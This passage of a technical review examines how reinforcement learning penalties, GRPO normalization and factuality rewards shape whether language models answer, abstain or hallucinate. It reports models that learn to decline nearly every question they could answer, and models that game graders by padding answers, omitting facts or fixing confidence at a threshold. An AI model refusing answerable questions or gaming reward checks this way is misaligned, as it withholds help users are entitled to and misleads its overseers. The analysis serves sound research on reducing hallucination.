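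$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,\big[\,m-\beta(v-v_0)\,\big]$$

Inside the square brackets, $m$ is the push from the reward and $-\beta(v-v_0)$ is the pull back towards the starting model. The factor in front multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, which is about 250 times smaller. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore hardly changes in either direction.

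The KL penalty also does little to discourage refusing everything. If a model starts out answering 88% of the time, the penalty for never answering is $\beta\log(1/0.12)$, or about $2.1\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.01, that is 0.02 points per question, while a wrong answer loses λ points. Standard RLHF measures the divergence as an average over the trained model's replies. Measuring it in the opposite direction, as an average over the starting model's replies, would make the penalty grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero.

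### What a collapse requires

If every question had its own $v$, the shrinking factor would only slow training. The bracket would still be positive for questions worth answering, so the model would eventually answer those and decline the rest. Che and colleagues prove that, in the kind of model they analyse, a collapse requires three conditions to hold at once.

One reason is that answering every question loses points on average. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ = 4.5 points, and a refusal scores 0. Answering then beats refusing only when the model is more than 82% likely to be right. If the model has a 25% chance of being right on four-fifths of the training questions and a 95% chance on the rest, answering loses an average of 3.1 points on each hard question and gains 0.7 on each easy one. Overall, it loses about 2.4 points per question.

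The questions must also share a bounded internal signal. In the analysis, $v$ is an offset shared by all questions, plus a weight times a confidence signal between 0 and 1. Lowering the offset reduces losses on hard questions quickly, but it also closes the gate on easy ones. To answer only the easy ones, the model needs a large weight on the signal, but that weight grows only with the logarithm of training time once the gate is nearly closed.

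Finally, abstaining must be a discrete action that replaces the answer. An abstention earns 0 whether or not the model would have been right, so its reward contains no information about what the model knows.

The first condition is probably common on hard questions. In the first AA-Omniscience results, all but three models scored below zero.

### Why the reward curve looks like progress

In the example above, the average reward starts at −2.4 and rises towards 0 as the model stops answering. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time, so doubling the training time roughly halves the loss. A developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement. The best policy would answer just the easy questions and earn about +0.15 on average, but that extra 0.15 is tiny compared with the gain from −2.4 to 0. Tracking coverage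 on questions the model is known to get right would reveal the problem much sooner.

The model can eventually stop refusing everything, because the weight on the confidence signal keeps growing. In one simulation with λ at 4.5, the average reward turned positive after about 11,500 units of training time. A version that always took the more likely of its two options didn't start answering until at least 30,000 units, and under some other settings it still hadn't started at 10 million. Mohamadi and colleagues' λ = 10 model declined nearly all the easy puzzles before it recovered, possibly in the same way. With λ at 10, answering every puzzle would lose an average of 0.65 points per puzzle, even at the 85% accuracy that their λ = 0 model reached.

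### How GRPO replaces the penalty

He and colleagues found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation often cancels the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues work out the effect on a model that rarely answers, where most groups contain at most one answer and the other replies are abstentions. In a group of eight, a lone right answer has a reward of 1, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the answer's advantage is +2.65. A lone wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9.

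For groups of size $G$, the average push towards answering is proportional to

$$(2q-1)\sqrt{G-1}$$

This changes sign at $q=1/2$, so the model is effectively training with a penalty of 1, whatever λ the developer chose. When λ is 4.5, an answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.65 points on average, but GRPO still makes the model more likely to give that answer.

The push reverses when answers become common in the group, because the size of the penalty matters again. For questions between 50% and 82%, the probability of answering can therefore settle at around one in $G$. The group size then determines how often the model guesses on these questions, and the penalty has little influence.

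Some developers discard groups in which every reply has the same reward and sample new ones. If the model answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so this filter discards almost every group. The filter doesn't prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues show that the expected push from the reward, per reply generated, is exactly the same with or without the filter.

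### The collapse in real language models

Che and colleagues first trained only a small gate on top of a frozen model, and their measurements closely matched their formulas. For example, when the model rarely answered, the push was the same at every penalty they tried.

They then trained all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's weights on short factual questions. Of these questions, 80% were ones the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so they could read the exact probability of answering. They left out GRPO's division to rule it out as the cause.

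On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. By step 8,000, it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer these questions, the model still got 94% to 97% right, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

A control experiment repeated each run without the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them, and the median stayed at 1.000 throughout. Losses on the hard questions had therefore closed the gate on the easy ones in the original runs. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below 10⁻⁹, compared with a reward gradient of 108 in the control.

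Qwen2.5-7B started out more cautious, answering only 51% of its answerable questions when it could decline. In a single run, its probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The probability rose again between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still declining many questions it could answer.

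These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a full language model, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary training. Both models are from the same family, the questions were short, and the researchers built the mixtures so that answering everything would lose points. They haven't tested models that can write "I don't know" in their own words at any point in a reply. The proof also doesn't cover a full network that uses the same parameters both to decide whether to answer and to write the answer, so the evidence for such networks is only experimental.

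### Why a penalty of one point often works

Wei and colleagues' TruthRL models, trained with λ at 1, kept answering. Che and colleagues give two reasons why this is compatible with their theory. First, when λ is 1, GRPO's effective penalty is also 1, so the division doesn't move the threshold. Second, a model that answers everything may not lose points on the training questions. The second reason is plausible for Wei and colleagues' tests with retrieved documents, where Llama got slightly more answers right than wrong before training. It is less convincing for the tests without documents, where Llama got many more answers wrong than right before training, yet lost only about one point of accuracy.

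A penalty of 1 can also make a model refuse everything. Gao and colleagues used this penalty to train Llama on NaturalQuestions, where the model initially got more answers wrong than right. With 64 questions in each training batch, it quickly began to decline every question. Every reply then got the same reward, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped. With batches of 128 or 256, accuracy dropped early in training, but the collapse was less severe.

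Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap" and trace it to the mix of replies in each group. Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only errors and abstentions. In such a group, an abstention always has a positive advantage if it gets a higher reward than an error. The model correctly learns to abstain on questions it can't answer, but it also starts abstaining on questions it can. Their explanation relies on GRPO's groups, while the experiments with Qwen show that a collapse can happen without GRPO's normalization.

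### Changing the reward during training

KARL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, delays most of the pressure to abstain. In the first stage, half of the training questions use a binary reward, under which a group of errors and abstentions has no effect because every reply scores 0. The other half use the reward described earlier, which pays for abstention only if no reply in the group is right. In the second stage, all questions use that reward. The table shows Llama's results on NaturalQuestions for different versions of the training:

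| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No binary reward in stage one | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Binary reward for half the questions | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Binary reward for all questions | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% |
| Half binary, without stage two | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |

When the entire first stage used the binary reward, the model stopped writing "I don't know" altogether. The second stage couldn't bring it back, because GRPO had no abstentions to reinforce.

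KARL's results also depend on the training questions. When Gao and colleagues used only questions that Llama already got right about 90% of the time, the trained model declined 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. With questions Llama got right about 10% of the time, the results were close to those from the normal mixture. KARL avoids the collapse in these tests, but a developer still has to choose the questions and when to switch stages.

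Pan and colleagues first tried changing the reward for abstaining directly, but this also changes the group's mean and standard deviation. In a group of eight responses with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, the right answer has an advantage of 1.89 under the ordinary ternary reward. Their formula raises the reward for abstaining to 0.5 for this group, which cuts the right answer's advantage to 1.26. In their test, the direct change lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points. They settled on TIAR, which adjusts only the abstentions' advantages after GRPO has calculated them, so the right answer keeps its advantage of 1.89.

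It is doubtful whether this would stop a collapse. TIAR makes no adjustment when every reply in a group is an abstention, because it then has no attempts to estimate difficulty from. The experiments don't settle the question, because they lasted only 20 steps and the model didn't collapse under the ordinary ternary reward either. With the adjustment at 0.3 times its normal strength, accuracy on one dataset was 37%, compared with 54% with no adjustment and 56% at half strength. Pan and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training, but such an erratic pattern could also be chance variation between runs.

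### Applying the threshold after training

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. As in Wu and colleagues' method, the model always answers with a confidence $c$, and a program applies the threshold afterwards. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=\alpha z+1-(c-z)^2$$

The slope of the expected reward with respect to the reported confidence $c$ is $2(q-c)$, which has no factor that shrinks to zero as $c$ falls. If a model reports 0% confidence in answers that are right 90% of the time, the slope is 1.8, so training strongly pushes the confidence up.

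With $\alpha=1$, this is the RLCR reward plus a constant. A calibrated model then earns $q^2$ on average, apart from the constant, so it has almost no incentive to improve on questions where $q$ is close to zero. Che and colleagues therefore recommend an $\alpha$ above 1 and use 2, which makes the average $q^2+q$.

They also warn against building the threshold into the confidence reward. In a simulation where the reward was the same for all confidences below a 75% threshold, the model's confidence fell to 75% and stayed there, because lowering it further didn't change the reward.

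In three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same mixture, coverage at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single 7B run reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. So the models didn't end up refusing everything, but these results are weak evidence that they learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 69% of the time and always states 69% confidence has a Brier score of 0.21. If the reported accuracy and Brier score cover the same questions, most of the improvement in the Brier score came from better answers.

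The confidence also came from a small probe that read the model's internal state after the question, not from the model's output. The repair remains untested for confidence that a model states in words.

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate answering from deciding when to abstain. They train the model only to answer correctly, then fit a confidence estimator and choose a threshold. They call this method Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS).

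To compare it fairly with models trained to abstain, they set the threshold so that both attempt the same number of questions. The table shows accuracy on attempted questions, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. UCPO is another reinforcement learning method that adjusts the advantage of abstentions. Both threshold methods use a probe to estimate confidence.

| Coverage set to match | Model trained to abstain | Starting model plus threshold | TAPS |
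|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 71.0% | 75.2% | 79.1% |
| TruthRL, reward of 0 for abstaining | 73.1% | 68.5% | 74.0% |
| UCPO | 68.0% | 73.9% | 77.5% |

TAPS clearly beats R-Tuning and UCPO, but its lead over TruthRL is small. TAPS did better in 17 of 27 comparisons with three versions of TruthRL. Its average lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering. TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models.

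Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the starting model would have got 84.3% wrong. Zhang and colleagues then withheld the same number of the starting model's answers, choosing those where ten further samples disagreed most in meaning. Of these answers, 84.6% were wrong, so TruthRL was no better than this method at choosing what to decline. Its advantage over the starting model came from giving more correct answers, which training for accuracy alone can also achieve.

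A threshold also makes coverage easy to control, whereas changing the reward for abstaining can have little effect. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, raising the reward from −1 to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and raising it further made little difference. A reward of −0.9 should lead the model to answer whenever it is more than 5% sure. GRPO's division probably explains the drop, because in a group of errors and abstentions it makes a gap of 0.1 points count as much as a gap of 1. The reward doesn't always have so little effect, since the same three values made a larger difference in Wei and colleagues' tests with documents.

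Adding a threshold to a model that already abstains can withhold more answers, but it can't recover answers the model never wrote. TAPS keeps every answer available, but its probe has to be trained on answers labelled right or wrong, and Zhang and colleagues fitted a new probe for each trained model. They tested it only on short factual questions of the same kind as those used in training. At the same coverage as TruthRL, about a quarter of the answers TAPS let through were still wrong.

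## How can training favour supported, cautious answers over long unsupported ones?

Most of the rewards described so far work only for questions with one right answer that a program can check. A request for a biography has no single right answer, and the reply may contain thirty claims, some true and some invented. Developers often give such replies to a grader, either a reward model or a general language model told to judge quality. Many graders reward detail whether or not it is true.

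### Why graders prefer detail

A made-up date makes a biography look as thorough as a real one does, and a grader can't tell the difference without checking the date. *REPA* (2025), a study of Russian-language text, notes that language-model judges often prefer longer replies because they seem more comprehensive, even when they are worse. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), model judges also favoured flattering replies about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for humans.

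Graders differ in whether they prefer long or short answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models tested favoured longer replies, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics. One model picked the right solution over a wrong one 84% of the time when the right solution was wordy, but only 50% of the time when it was concise. Another picked the right solution 56% of the time when it was wordy and 81% of the time when it was concise.

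Rewarding a model for high ratings from a language-model grader can increase hallucination. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B this way, using a grader that rated answers from 0 to 10. The share of false or unsupported claims in the model's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. Correcting the factual error in one sample answer raised the grader's rating by only 0.1.

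### Checking a long answer claim by claim

The alternative is to check the facts. A language model first splits the answer into atomic claims. For example, it splits "Marie Curie, an inspiring scientist, was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" into four claims: she was born in Warsaw, was born in 1867, won a Nobel Prize in physics, and won one in chemistry. A search then finds passages about each claim, and a language model decides whether they support it. The answer's precision is the share of its claims that are supported.

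FActScore (2023) does this for biographies. VeriScore (2024) covers more topics because it searches the web, and it skips statements that nobody could verify, such as "Curie was inspiring."

The checker may mark a true claim about an obscure person as unsupported simply because its search didn't find the right page. The original VeriScore also takes about two minutes per answer, which is impractical when training has to score thousands of them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by checking all the claims at once, but they needed 32 high-end processors for the checking alone.

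### Scoring two answers

Suppose a model writes two biographies of the same person. The long one makes ten claims, seven of them supported, and the short one makes four claims, all supported. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims and $T$ the total. The table shows what each answer earns under several rewards:

| Reward | Long answer (7 of 10) | Short answer (4 of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision term, $S/(1+T)$ | 0.64 | 0.80 |
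| Precision term + 0.1 × $\ln(1+S)$ | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Precision term + 0.5 × $\ln(1+S)$ | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 1 |

The logarithm is a bonus for detail, equal to 2.08 for the long answer and 1.61 for the short one. The long answer therefore scores higher once the weight on the bonus exceeds 0.164/0.470, or about 0.35. The all-or-nothing reward gives the long answer 0 if the evidence contradicts any of its three unsupported claims.

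These rewards also differ in when they encourage a model to add another claim. If the new claim has probability $p$ of being supported, the precision term becomes $(S+p)/(2+T)$ on average, which is an improvement exactly when $p$ is greater than the current score, $S/(1+T)$. The model should therefore add a fifth claim to the short answer only if it is more than 80% sure of it, but should add an eleventh to the long answer if it is more than 64% sure. A detail bonus of weight 0.1 lowers the threshold for the short answer to 72%.

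An extra claim can never increase the all-or-nothing reward. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing the check, an answer with four claims earns the reward 81% of the time and one with ten claims earns it 60% of the time. An answer that makes no claims always earns it, so something other than this reward has to keep the answers informative.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

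Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use the first kind of reward, with a third term for relevance:

$$R=\frac{S}{1+T}+w\ln(1+S)+v\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. A reply in the wrong format scores −1. Adding 1 to the total avoids division by zero and slightly favours longer answers of equal precision. For example, four out of four gives 0.80, and twenty out of twenty gives 0.95.

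They started with Llama-3.1-8B and 7,000 questions written by another model. For 3,000 of the questions, they sampled ten answers each and fine-tuned the model on the most precise answer to each question. They then ran GRPO on the other 4,000, without dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

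| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO: precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO: precision and detail ($w$ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO: precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO: all three ($w$ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
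| GRPO: all three ($w$ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main model uses precision and relevance and sets $w$ to 0. It halved unsupported claims per answer, from 22.1 to 10.8, and added more than five supported ones. The version with precision and detail had the highest precision in the table but the worst win rate, partly because it padded its answers with true but irrelevant claims. DPO reached almost the same precision as the main model, but GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers to those of the DPO model.

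In the two-answer example, a weight of 0.1 is too small to make the long answer win, yet in training it nearly doubled the number of supported claims and pushed the win rate below 50%. During training, the model can keep adding claims in which it has fairly high confidence, each for a small gain, rather than choosing between two fixed answers.

These results call for caution because training and testing both used VeriScore, though with different checking models, and no humans reviewed the answers. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce the gains using a tenth of the published amount of training.

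### Rewarding only answers without a contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues used a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). An answer scores 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

The training prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, the researchers searched the web in advance and stored up to ten pages. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages for each answer, and Qwen3-32B compares them with the whole answer at once. Because this skips claim extraction, it processes two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

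They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and compared the result with other methods. For long answers, the table gives the share of claims without support, averaged over biographies and descriptions of other real-world subjects. For short answers, it gives the error rate when the model could say "I don't know", averaged over PopQA (simple facts about subjects of varying fame) and GPQA. AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers a model's replies to general requests over a reference model's, correcting for length.

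| Training | Long answers: unsupported claims | Short answers: errors | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| RL, language-model judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| RL, VeriScore (continuous) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

For long answers, Binary RAR was only slightly better than the continuous reward at removing unsupported claims, but it preserved the quality of replies much better. AlpacaEval scores fell by less than a point with Binary RAR and by 12.5 points with the continuous reward. The average score on ten benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics and programming, rose from 61.6 before training to 62.2 with Binary RAR. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, showed the same pattern, with unsupported claims falling from 66.2%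 to 37.7%.

The biographies became much shorter, with the average number of claims falling from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while the number of unsupported claims fell from about 21 to about 5.

On short questions, the model mostly learned to abstain. The percentages of right answers follow from the other reported figures:

| | PopQA: before | PopQA: after | GPQA: before | GPQA: after |
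|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Declined | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |

On PopQA, errors fell by 44 percentage points and correct answers by only 2.4. The trade-off was less favourable on GPQA, where errors fell by about 22 points and correct answers by 4.6. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before on both tests, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

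"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a right answer, while an error gets 0. This is equivalent to an infinite λ in the ternary reward, because the model gains by abstaining whenever it isn't completely certain. Surprisingly, the model still answers questions. Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to make it keep the answers it is confident about and change mainly the ones likely to be wrong.

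In one test with the KL penalty's strength, β, set to 0.001, the model learned to write very short answers that said little, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. But the successful Qwen3-8B run in the table also used 0.001, so β can't be the only factor.

The length of training may matter as well. The researchers stopped a run when any of the ten benchmarks of general ability fell by more than 10%. This is a sensible precaution, but because the scores determined when to stop, they are not an independent test of whether training preserved quality. They still show a difference between the rewards. The run with the continuous reward lost 23% on AlpacaEval even though it stopped after 1,000 steps, half the usual number.

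Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested which part of the design prevents the loss of quality. One variant kept the binary score but calculated it from individual claims, giving 1 point if VeriScore exceeded 0.5. Another kept the whole-answer check but had the verifier give a rating from 0 to 10. A third rewarded the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict. All three lowered AlpacaEval scores, so neither a binary score nor a whole-answer check was enough on its own.

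The reward has two gaps. The verifier accepts any claim that the documents don't mention, so a fabrication too obscure to appear in them isn't penalized. More importantly, the reward never penalizes omissions. The verifier's instructions state that "Omitting information is not a factual error." An answer about a drug can therefore leave out its most dangerous side effect and still receive the full reward, and a judge that compares general quality may also miss the omission.

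### Rewarding the facts an answer should contain

Penalizing omissions requires a list of what a good answer would include. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build that list from the model's own knowledge. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. They remove duplicates and trivia from the supported claims and use the rest as a checklist. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small reward model to estimate whether a claim is true.

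The reward during reinforcement learning has three main parts. Recall is the share of all checklist facts that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the share that are correct among the checklist facts the answer mentions. Truthfulness is the reward model's average score for all the claims in the answer. Smaller terms cover general quality, length and format. Calculating the reward requires no searches during training, so after a one-off preparation of 20 hours, scoring an answer takes about 2 seconds, compared with 10.6 seconds using FActScore.

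Suppose the checklist for the biography in the earlier example has eight facts. The long answer states seven of them and makes three unsupported claims about other things, while the short answer states four. If the reward model judges every claim correctly and truthfulness counts for half the reward, with a quarter for each of the other parts, the long answer scores 0.82 and the short one 0.88. If all three parts count equally, the long answer scores higher, at 0.86 to 0.83. Under both weightings, an answer with only the seven supported claims scores higher than either, and an empty answer scores 0.

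Li and colleagues tested these weights on Qwen2.5-14B. Precision and recall in the table come from LongWiki, a test of long answers based on Wikipedia. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 32. The win rate comes from LongFact, another set of long-answer questions, and compares each version with the untrained model.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
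| No training | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| All three parts equal | 49.0% | 69.5% | 96.4% |
| Half truthfulness | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the most precise answers, but they contained little more than half as many facts, and the judge usually preferred the untrained model. Adding the checklist prevented that loss. The untrained model had only been pretrained, not taught to follow instructions, so the high win rates against it are less impressive than they look.

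A test on the instruction-tuned version of the same model is closer to how a developer would use the method. On LongFact, recall rose from 41.2% to 68.6%, while precision rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%. For a model that is already fairly accurate, the method mainly makes answers more complete.

The checklist can include only facts that appear in at least one of the model's eight samples. If none of them mentions the side effect, an answer isn't penalised for leaving it out. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want to train the model to express its existing knowledge, not to teach it new facts.

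### Leaving doubtful steps out of the answer

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) let the model explore ideas freely while it reasons, but teach it to leave the doubtful ones out of its final answer. They call this calibration-aware generation.

Their method uses supervised fine-tuning rather than a reward. The model first writes its reasoning and an answer to each of 5,000 questions. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and the step gets the label "reliable" if the share of supported claims is above a threshold and "unreliable" otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, removing or toning down anything from an unreliable step and adding nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model then trains on the labelled reasoning followed by the rewritten answer, so that it learns to label its own reasoning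 steps and adjust its answers to match.

Smaller models also go through a second stage, in which they write their own answers and a larger model trained in the same way corrects their token probabilities. The table compares both stages with the two rewards described above, which Luo and colleagues reran. The score combines precision with the number of supported claims, averaged over five benchmarks.

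| Model | No training | Continuous reward | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware | With second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | – |

Calibration-aware generation did best on every model. In the reruns, neither of the two rewards made much difference to Qwen3-8B, the model on which Binary RAR had originally done well, but both raised Llama's score by more than six points. The reruns used a different score from the original study, and perhaps different training settings, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They do suggest that a developer can't count on getting the published gains with a new setup.

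A method that trained models to refuse whole questions scored 30.2 with Qwen3-8B, less than half the untrained model's score. A model that refuses to write a biography because three of its ten claims are doubtful also withholds the other seven.

The labels affect what the model writes. When Luo and colleagues switched "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the answers got longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter. With the correct labels, answers were 56% to 63% shorter than before training. Some of the lost text may have been useful, because the score doesn't reward supported claims beyond the number expected for the topic, so the model can cut them without lowering the score.

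*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) takes a similar approach but gives each claim a confidence score and filters out those that score too low. Wu and colleagues highlight doubtful steps, which leaves the decision to the reader but doesn't shorten the answer.

### Answering or abstaining from supplied documents

Many chatbots receive documents from a search engine or a company's files before they answer. A cautious model should use the documents when they contain the answer and say so when they don't. One way to train for this is TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues, which uses a fixed ternary reward.

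Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, adjust that reward in two ways. An answer earns

$$2z-1-\tfrac12(c-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. A wrong answer therefore earns −1.41 at 90% confidence and −1.05 at 30%. The penalty never makes a wrong answer worth more than −1, so the model can't profit from being wrong with low confidence.

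The reward for an abstention depends on the other answers in the group. The method uses the numbers of right and wrong answers to estimate the probability $u$ that the model's accuracy on this question is below 50%, then gives the abstention a reward of $u-\tfrac12$. If one of the other answers is right and two are wrong, $u$ is 0.69 and the reward is 0.19. The reward is 0.44 if all three are wrong and −0.44 if all three are right. A group of only abstentions still provides no training signal, so this reward can't correct a model that already declines every question.

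The researchers gave every method the same five Wikipedia passages per question. The averages below cover NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA and follow from their reported scores:

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
| Llama3-8B | CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL | 38.3% | 22.9% | 38.8% |
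| Qwen2.5-7B | CalibraRL | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% |

With CalibraRL, Qwen gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Llama lost about as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones, so CalibraRL is better for Llama only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. Llama's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 65% to 69%, but this is partly because it abstained more often. The calibration error of the token probabilities, averaged over both models, fell from 35 points before training to 24, which is still large.

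CalibraRL checks only whether the final answer is right, so a model can earn the reward by answering from memory and ignoring the documents. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model to show where its answer came from. If the documents are sufficient, the model must quote the relevant sentences before answering. Otherwise, it must include a disclaimer and may still answer from memory afterwards, which is hedging rather than abstention in this report's terms.

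To make the training data, the researchers run several search systems on each question. For half of the examples, they make sure the results include the passage with the answer. For the other half, they replace that passage with another from the search data. The replacement is often on a related topic, so the model can't detect missing evidence just by noticing that the documents are irrelevant.

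The reward comes in stages. A reply in the wrong format earns 0, and one in the right format earns 0.5. Correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient adds 1 point. Only a model that correctly chooses to quote evidence can then earn more, depending on how closely its quotation and answer match the references. A lucky guess without evidence therefore stays at 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on questions about scientific papers (QASPER) and on HotpotQA. Each entry gives the percentage before and after training:

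| Model | Test | Correct when the evidence was there | Disclaimer when it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | QASPER | 78.8 → 74.3 | 42.2 → 74.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 89.5 → 91.6 | 60.8 → 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QASPER | 70.6 → 70.1 | 30.7 → 74.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 27.4 → 88.9 | 89.2 → 44.6 |

On QASPER, both models became much better at detecting missing evidence and lost few correct answers. On HotpotQA, Llama went from declining too often to answering too often, and after training it missed more than half of the cases where evidence was absent. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

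Training seems to need examples with missing evidence. ARENA, an earlier method whose reward doesn't allow for missing evidence, cut Qwen3-4B's rate of correct disclaimers on QASPER from 42.2% to 20.7%. GRACE avoids this, but it needs training questions for which someone has already marked the sentences that contain the answer. It also doesn't score answers the model gives from memory, so it doesn't directly reward making those guesses more accurate.

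## How are synthetic failure examples made, and what do they teach?

GRACE trains a model on examples with missing evidence, where it would otherwise hallucinate, and shows it the reply it should give. Researchers also make such examples by relabelling questions a model gets wrong, making answerable problems unanswerable, and creating artificial tasks. The method matters because a model can learn any feature that separates the synthetic examples from ordinary ones, which isn't always a lack of knowledge.

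### Relabelling what the model gets wrong

In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues had a model answer every question in a training set once and compared its answers with the answer key. If the correct answer is Paris and the model answers Paris, the question goes into a "certain" set. Otherwise, it goes into an "uncertain" set. In the main version, every training example keeps the correct answer and adds "I am sure" for certain questions or "I am unsure" for uncertain ones. In a simpler version, "I don't know" replaces the answer to each uncertain question.

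Another variant samples ten answers to each question and labels as uncertain the half of the questions whose answers vary most. It measures variation by entropy, which is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two, and 2.30 if they all differ. This labeling doesn't require the answer key, though the training examples still contain the correct answers.

After R-Tuning, LLaMA-7B declined 97% of the questions in FalseQA, up from 9%. But FalseQA consists of questions that contradict common sense, and a model should decline all of them, so a model that declined every question it was ever asked would score 100%.

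Gao and colleagues tested the "I don't know" version on questions that do have answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions and also tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions:

| Training | NaturalQuestions: right / wrong / declined | ARC-Challenge: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt allows abstention | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 81.7 / 18.0 / 0.3 |
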